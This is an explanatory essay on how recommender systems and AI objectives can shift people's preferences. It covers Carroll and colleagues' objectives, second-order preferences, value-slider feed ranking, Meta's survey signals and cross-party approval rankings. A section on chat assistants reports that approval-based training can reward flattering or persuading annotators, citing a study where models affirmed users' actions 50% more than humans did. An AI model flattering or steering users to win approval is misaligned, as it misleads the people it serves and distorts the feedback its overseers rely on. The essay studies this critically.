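Under the constrained objective, the system may maximize real-time reward only with policies that leave the person's cognitive state to develop exactly as it would have without the system. This protects Bob and Derek, but it would also rule out an Italian tutor whose pupils come to love Italian. In most of the paper's examples, it permits only inaction.

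Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a standard that allows some influence. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, the system picks one that it can't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

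The idea extends a test for nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they judge it afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could make people approve of it, and suggested that people should have to agree both before and after the nudge. Bob's conversion passes Paul and Sunstein's test but not Pettigrew's.

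Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the standard would often recommend doing nothing in real settings. They slightly overstate this when they say that inaction always meets the standard, since in Taylor's case everyone would prefer either career to inaction. But their worry is reasonable, because the standard gives a veto to every self the system could produce, including ones it never will. Suppose Bob would enjoy some good science programmes, but a converted Bob would think them propaganda. The standard forbids the system from showing them, even if it would never convert him.

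A feed also has no obvious "do nothing" policy to use as a baseline. It could show posts in chronological order, at random, or not at all, and a policy that beats one of these baselines might not beat another.

For someone who starts in the ordinary state, the eight objectives lead to these results in Carroll and colleagues' examples:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step |
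| Final | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Shows news |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the Bob chosen | Depends on the Derek chosen | Depends on the reader chosen |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
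| Unambiguously desirable | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

The last two do best partly because doing nothing is a good choice in all three examples. It would be a poor choice for a tutor or a therapist, whose clients come to them to change.

### Two people with the same numbers

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

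These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the system's actions have the same effects. Many people would say that the trainer may nudge Diana but that the feed should not convert Bob. If they are right, no objective based only on the ratings and how they change can give the correct answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues don't insist on this verdict, since nudging Diana against her current wishes could be paternalistic. But anyone who treats the two cases differently must be relying on something other than the numbers.

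Pettigrew's theory of how to choose for a changing self takes a weighted average of the selves' utilities. It gives a definite answer in Bob's case once the weights are set. If converted Bob has weight w and ordinary Bob has weight 1 − w, conspiracy content is worth 200w − 100 at each step and doing nothing is worth 10 − 110w. Under this theory, the system should convert Bob if converted Bob's weight is above about 35%. The same threshold applies to Diana, so anyone who wants different answers has to give her energetic self more weight than converted Bob, and nothing in the ratings justifies that.

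One possible reason is how the change came about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which change without the person intending it. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose a streaming service drops its long documentaries. A subscriber misses them for a month and then stops caring. Her ratings recover, so by the real-time objective the service is doing as well as before. But if she stopped wanting documentaries only because she couldn't have them, her contentment is poor evidence that the service still gives her what is good for her.

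This can't mean that every adaptation is suspect. A runner with a bad knee may come to prefer swimming, and it would be odd to tell him that his enjoyment doesn't count. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences, so the point remains in dispute. Still, knowing where a preference came from could help distinguish Bob from Diana.

### Asking people what they want to want

Second-order preferences might also separate the two cases. Tired Diana might say that she doesn't want a nudge but wishes she were someone who did, while ordinary Bob doesn't want to become a believer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't express such preferences directly, and suggest letting a reward function rate the move from one cognitive state to another. If Diana rated her change positively and Bob rated his negatively, the two cases would no longer be identical.

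Ashton and Franklin, who would judge changes this way, think second-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change whether she wants to be healthy. They propose consent as a remedy. A recommender that could predict how a film or a series of posts would change someone could ask her first, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. It could also show her what it has inferred, for example that she likes musicals from the 1970s, and let her say whether it is right.

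People have preferences about how their preferences change, as well as about the result. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences. A woman may be happy to develop a taste for opera by attending performances, but object if an app gave her the same taste subliminally. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Someone who loves football and vaguely wishes he liked museums may still be right to spend Saturday at a match.

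But a system could change second-order preferences too. Ashton and Franklin admit this and say nobody knows how easy it would be. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) gives reasons to think feeds already do it without anyone planning it. He argues that people construct their second-order desires partly through what others tell them. A lawyer may begin to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law.

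A feed can have the same effect as the colleague. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify recommended more and more series and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. This seems a good outcome, and a consent screen based on what House already knew about herself might have prevented it.

In a less happy case that Brown imagines, Farah is a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she has been behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her relatives to resist this. The recommender actually selected the posts based on her neighbourhood. The feed has strengthened her wish to be a certain kind of person by giving her a false belief about who she is now. Brown proposes that recommenders explain which similarities their selections are based on, though he accepts that the most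 complex ones are still hard to explain.

The economist David George offered a test of when the reply succeeds. As Carroll and colleagues summarize his work, second-order preferences can still be used to judge a change as long as they don't change along with ordinary ones. A smoker who becomes more addicted usually still wishes he didn't want cigarettes, so that wish can be used to judge the change. But Bob's second-order preferences change along with his ordinary ones. Once converted, he wants conspiracy content and is proud of wanting it, because he thinks he has seen through a lie.

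Kanwal and Tran would turn second-order preferences into limits on what a system may do. One limit caps how much a person with her final preferences would object to what the system did. Like the final objective, this limit alone would permit Bob's conversion, because converted Bob has no objections. Their proposal also includes protection against manipulation, which might rule out the conversion, but they present the mathematics as a sketch.

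Asking for consent in advance handles Bob's case better, because the system would have to ask him while he still disliked the idea. But it works only if the system can predict the change and describe it honestly. The warning "These videos may convince you that the moon landings were fake" is clear enough for Bob to refuse, but "These posts may affect how you see yourself" would have given House and Farah very little information. Second-order preferences therefore help most with changes that people can foresee, such as learning to like classical music or giving up cigarettes, and least with gradual changes that also alter what people hope to become.

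### Flattery from chat assistants

The same problem arises with chat assistants trained on people's approval. In RLHF, an annotator rates an answer after reading it, when it has already affected her. Carroll and colleagues argue that if each word the model writes counts as a step, this setup resembles the final objective, and an answer can score well by persuading or flattering the annotator.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that, across 11 leading models, assistants affirmed users' actions 50% more than human advisers did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Even a brief conversation with a flattering assistant left people more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. People also trusted the flattering assistant more, so a developer who trained on their approval would reward flattery.

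Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding. An assistant that tells him he had every right to do so may get a better rating than one that suggests an apology, and may also leave him surer of himself. But he could have given the higher rating just because he liked hearing that he was right. To show an influence incentive in the strict sense, researchers would have to find that the assistant got a better rating because it changed his mind. The study also measured attitudes and intentions, not preferences, and didn't train a model on the ratings.

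Developers have already run into this problem. *Position* (2026), an essay calling for language models that serve users' well-being, notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that flattered people too much. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human judgements about AI answers and found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

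## Ranking feeds by stated values instead of engagement

A company can look for better evidence than engagement without first deciding which of a person's selves should judge her feed. It can ask her what she wants to see and rank posts by her answers. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have tried this by having people choose values, such as caring, tradition or achievement, and using a language model to find the posts that express them.

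### From chosen values to a ranking

Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues describe the method in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They use the same 19 basic values as the audit of X's For You feed. They give the language model GPT-4o a post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two posts they scored by hand. The model then scores the post on each value, from 0 (doesn't support it) to 6 (strongly supports it).

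The user gives each value a weight between −1, to see less of it, and 1, to see more. Values she leaves alone have a weight of 0. The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₉s₁₉

Here w is the user's weight for a value and s is the post's score for it. The posts with the highest totals come first, and tied posts keep the order X gave them.

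Suppose a user sets caring to 1, nature to 0.5 and power to −1, and X has three posts to rank for her. Suppose also that X's engagement score gives a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as in Twitter's published code.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Engagement score | Caring | Nature | Power | Value total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician boasts of crushing his rivals | 2% | 3% | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
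| A friend describes nursing her father | 12% | 1% | 0.39 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Neighbours plant trees at a care home | 15% | 0.5% | 0.29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The value ranking reverses the engagement ranking, which puts the politician's post first only because she may argue with him. But the value ranking also puts the tree-planting post above her friend's, even though she might well care more about her friend than about the trees. This happens because the labels don't record who wrote a post, and the tree-planting post earns points for two of her values.

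The researchers checked the labels against human ratings of 4,562 posts. GPT-4o's scores differed from the raters' average by 0.95 points, while a single rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model is therefore about as good as a person at labeling posts, but people disagree a good deal about which values a post expresses.

### What the user studies found

In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared two versions of their own feed, one ranked by a value they had rated highly and one ranked by X, and said which contained more of that value. Across four values, they picked the feed ranked by the value 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this is what we would expect if people recognized the right feed about half the time and guessed otherwise. They were right 90% of the time for caring, but only 47%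 for avoiding upsetting others.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to pick out their own feed. Those who had changed one slider were right in 73% of trials, and those who had changed more were right in 62%. By the same reasoning, the first group actually recognized their feed in about 45% of trials and the second in about 23%. Recognition did not fall much further as people changed more sliders.

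So people can often see the sliders' effect. But they may recognize a feed without preferring it, and each person used the system for only one session.

For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order agreed with X's on about 53% of pairs of posts, barely more than chance. The team concludes that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion is fair for the order of these posts, but X's algorithm had already selected all of them, so the comparison can't show how well the selection suited people.

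Members of the same group have built the method into a browser extension that works on X itself. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of 78 values, including humour and factual accuracy, drawn from six published lists. The extension collects about 70 posts each time the user scrolls for more. A smaller language model scores them from 0 to 2 on the user's chosen values, and the extension then reorders them. This process takes five to ten seconds.

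Ten of the 12 people Kolluri and colleagues interviewed preferred the full library to a single list of values. Some hadn't thought about the values in their feeds before. One saw "obedient" in the list, thought of "trad wife" videos, and decided she didn't want to see them. In a larger experiment, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes and re-ranked their feeds about seven times on average. Those with the full library set weights for about half of the values. More cheerful posts and less spam were among the most popular choices.

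### Survey answers as a ranking signal

Platforms have mostly done something simpler and asked users about single posts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Only a tiny share of viewings produce an answer, so Meta trains a small model to predict what other viewers would have said. Its inputs include the main system's predictions, such as how likely someone is to like or share the video. Meta then gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and moves those with low predicted interest down.

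When Meta's earlier rules marked a video as matching a viewer's interests, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model, which was based on asking people what interested them, raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

A company's choice of question matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, compare three questions: whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth her time, and how likely she was to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model predicting who would come back the next day was 78% accurate without the answer about returning and 83% accurate with it. The other two answers made no significant difference.

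The team then ranked videos using predicted answers about returning. They boosted a video if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 76% and demoted it if the chance was below 38%. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

Bakhshi and colleagues call this approach user-centred, but they ask people what they expect to do, not whether they are glad to do it. The party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example could truthfully say he was very likely to come back for more potato chips. "Was this video worth your time?" is closer to what he would ask on reflection. A company that chose its survey questions by how well they predicted retention would have dropped that question.

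*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that members of the film site MovieLens predicted their own ratings better than recommenders did. Most of the films they rated were among the hundred the site ranked highest for them. Within that group, the site's predictions hardly distinguished films a member would like from those they wouldn't.

### Posts that opposed groups both approve of

Another design ranks posts by whether two groups that usually disagree both like them. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of post A, while 45% of each party approve of post B. In an audience split evenly between the parties, A has the higher average approval, by 50% to 45%. A rule that counts only the less favourable group's approval puts B first, by 45% to 10%.

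X already applies this idea to fact-checks. It publishes a note if contributors with differing viewpoints agree that the note is accurate, according to The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* (2025). In June 2025, X began a pilot to find ordinary posts that also appeal to people with differing viewpoints. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that selected contributors rate posts that have some early likes, and X uses the ratings to develop an open-source algorithm. X said the ratings would not affect how many people saw a post, Social Media Today reported, so the pilot could not show how such a ranking would affect engagement.

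In a much larger trial that did change people's feeds, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. One ranking, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. People given this ranking spent less time on X, with no clear change on Facebook or Reddit. The estimated effect was less hostility between the parties, but it was not statistically significant.

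Combining all five rankings gave a clearer result. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

Two rankings accounted for most of that decline. One added news from credible outlets, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. Stray and colleagues suggest the added posts may have displaced posts that users valued. Another ranking promoted compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. It reduced hostility without significantly worsening people's experiences. This suggests a feed can become less hostile without becoming less pleasant, though the differences between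 rankings are uncertain.

Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users. One of its three feeds demoted people who posted extremely often and made toxic posts less likely to appear. This feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people continued to enjoy the platform.

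### Telling the feed what to show

Users can also tell the feed directly what they want. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) introduced a way to do this in ordinary language. A user writes a post beginning "Dear Algo" and asks, for example, for more basketball during a live game or less about a series she hasn't finished. Others can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds. Each request lasts up to three days, according to Social Media Today.

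Instagram added a related control for its Reels videos two months earlier. The control shows people what the software has inferred about their interests and lets them change it, according to Android Central's *Threads made it easy for me to control my feed's algorithm*. Showing the inferences helps in a way that instructions alone don't, since a user can't correct an inference she doesn't know about.

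The time limit on Threads suits wants that come and go. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) bases its controls on the difference between these wants and lasting tastes. It sorts the posts a user has liked into groups that reflect her purposes, such as browsing for fun or researching for work, and places the groups on a map. She blends her feed by moving a cursor between the groups, and uses a slider to set how much her general taste counts.

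Five researchers tried it for 15 minutes each. Three of them readily grouped topics they usually explored together. One liked being able to let a niche interest appear only occasionally, because ordinary feeds had kept showing it after a brief look. Another was searching for something specific and could barely see a difference between nearby positions on the map. A sample this small can suggest improvements but can't show how many people would want such a control.

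### Steering the algorithm with clicks

Many people already steer their feeds by changing what they click. Some like posts they have no strong feelings about so that the algorithm will show them less of something else. The results are uncertain, and even buttons made for this purpose don't always work. One person Kolluri and colleagues interviewed said that "Not Interested" had no lasting effect because one mistake brought the topic back.

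People also click to change what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026), and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, for this reason. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organized to promote books by marginalized authors.

Fedorova and colleagues model when this works. The recommender observes only some of people's tastes and uses collaborative filtering to fill in the rest. If most readers like bestsellers and a few like niche books, the niche pattern may be too weak for the recommender to detect, so it offers everyone bestsellers. When enough bestseller readers also rate a niche book highly, the pattern becomes strong enough to detect. If they overdo it, the recommender will misclassify them as niche readers too.

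The team simulated such a campaign with reading records from the website Goodreads. In the simulation, 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books each added one of ten niche books, along with others by the same authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with little loss of accuracy overall. But few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the people who don't share the taste being promoted.

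In the model, a campaign against a platform's algorithm can benefit the platform if it values engagement, because the campaign creates extra activity. This is true even if people would rather not have to click so much. The extra clicks also make it harder to infer preferences, since a reader who adds a novel to help its author leaves the same record as one who wants to read it. People could use the same method to make a book less visible.

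### Misread preferences and changed ones

| Design | Problem it mainly addresses | What happened to engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Value sliders | Misread preferences | Not measured |
| Survey answers | Misread preferences | Rose by 5.2% in Meta's Reels test |
| Approval across parties | Changed attitudes | Less time on X, no clear change on Facebook or Reddit |
| Instructions and maps | Misread preferences, especially passing ones | Not measured in the Tasteply trial |
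| Collective clicking | Misread minority tastes | Rises in the model |

Survey answers don't prevent a feed from changing what people want. If months of boxing clips have given a viewer a taste for boxing, she will truthfully say the clips match her interests, and the company will show her more.

Value sliders give a little more protection, because the weights stay where she set them while her clicks change from day to day. But the extension can only reorder posts that X has already selected, and X keeps learning from her clicks. Fixed weights could also hold her to tastes she has outgrown, as the penalties for preference shift could in simulations. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recommend letting people revisit their settings, but if her feed had changed her values, she would then carry that change into her sliders. Sliders therefore address both problems, but they only partly address the feed's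 effect on what people want.

Ranking by cross-party approval addresses how feeds affect people, whether or not they would have chosen the posts. It is also a deliberate attempt to influence them. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this raises serious ethical questions and say they want to make conflict more constructive, not to impose agreement. Their surveys measured attitudes, not whether people came to want different things.

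### Objections and replies

Values are a coarse way to describe what someone wants to read. In the three-post example, suppose the politician's post instead furiously attacked a rival for closing a children's hospital. GPT-4o might reasonably give it 6 for caring and 0 for power. It would then tie with the tree-planting post, and because tied posts stay in X's order, the angry post would come first again.

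A larger library helps with this. People who had a single list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, but those with all 78 values gave it 0.07, perhaps because they could choose more specific values such as tolerance or compassion. People could be even more precise in plain language, for example by asking for posts about caring only when they concern politics. However, the slider experiments suggest that people find it harder to recognize the result of a complicated request.

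People may also state ideals that they wouldn't want a feed to enforce. Someone might set humility to 1 and then miss the gossip. But sliders let her see the result and change her mind, which a questionnaire doesn't. People seem to do this, since the average correlation between their slider settings and their questionnaire answers was only 0.39. A better test would give people the sliders for several months, with an easy way back to the ordinary feed, and record how many kept using them.

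That test might also show how few people bother to say what they want. Most of the MovieLens prompts went unanswered, and *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with weekly surveys on a news recommender whose readers were unpaid volunteers. Low response is less of a problem for surveys than for sliders, because a model can use a few people's answers to predict everyone else's. Meta also gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, but this corrects only for differences the company can measure. If people who resent the app skip its questions, their complaints will still be missing after Meta gives more weight to others of the same age and habits.

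A feed that follows people's wishes could become an echo chamber. Ziv Epstein, who worked on the value sliders, told Stanford HAI that the extension could lead to feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes. Milli and colleagues' ranking by stated preference had a similar effect, since most of the posts it removed were by users' political opponents. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can move a value from its usual level, or adding posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. Either remedy would sometimes override what users asked for, so someone would have to decide how much variety is good for them.

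Finally, platforms might lose revenue. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept that companies often let engagement decide what they launch, and expect them to use values alongside it. In the trials so far, using better evidence of what people want didn't always reduce engagement. Meta's survey signal increased it, and so did most of the rankings in Stray and colleagues' trial on X. But on Facebook those rankings reduced use by 0.37 minutes a day, or more than two hours a year for each user. Companies also choose which of their own tests to publish, so the survey results may make the method look better than it is.
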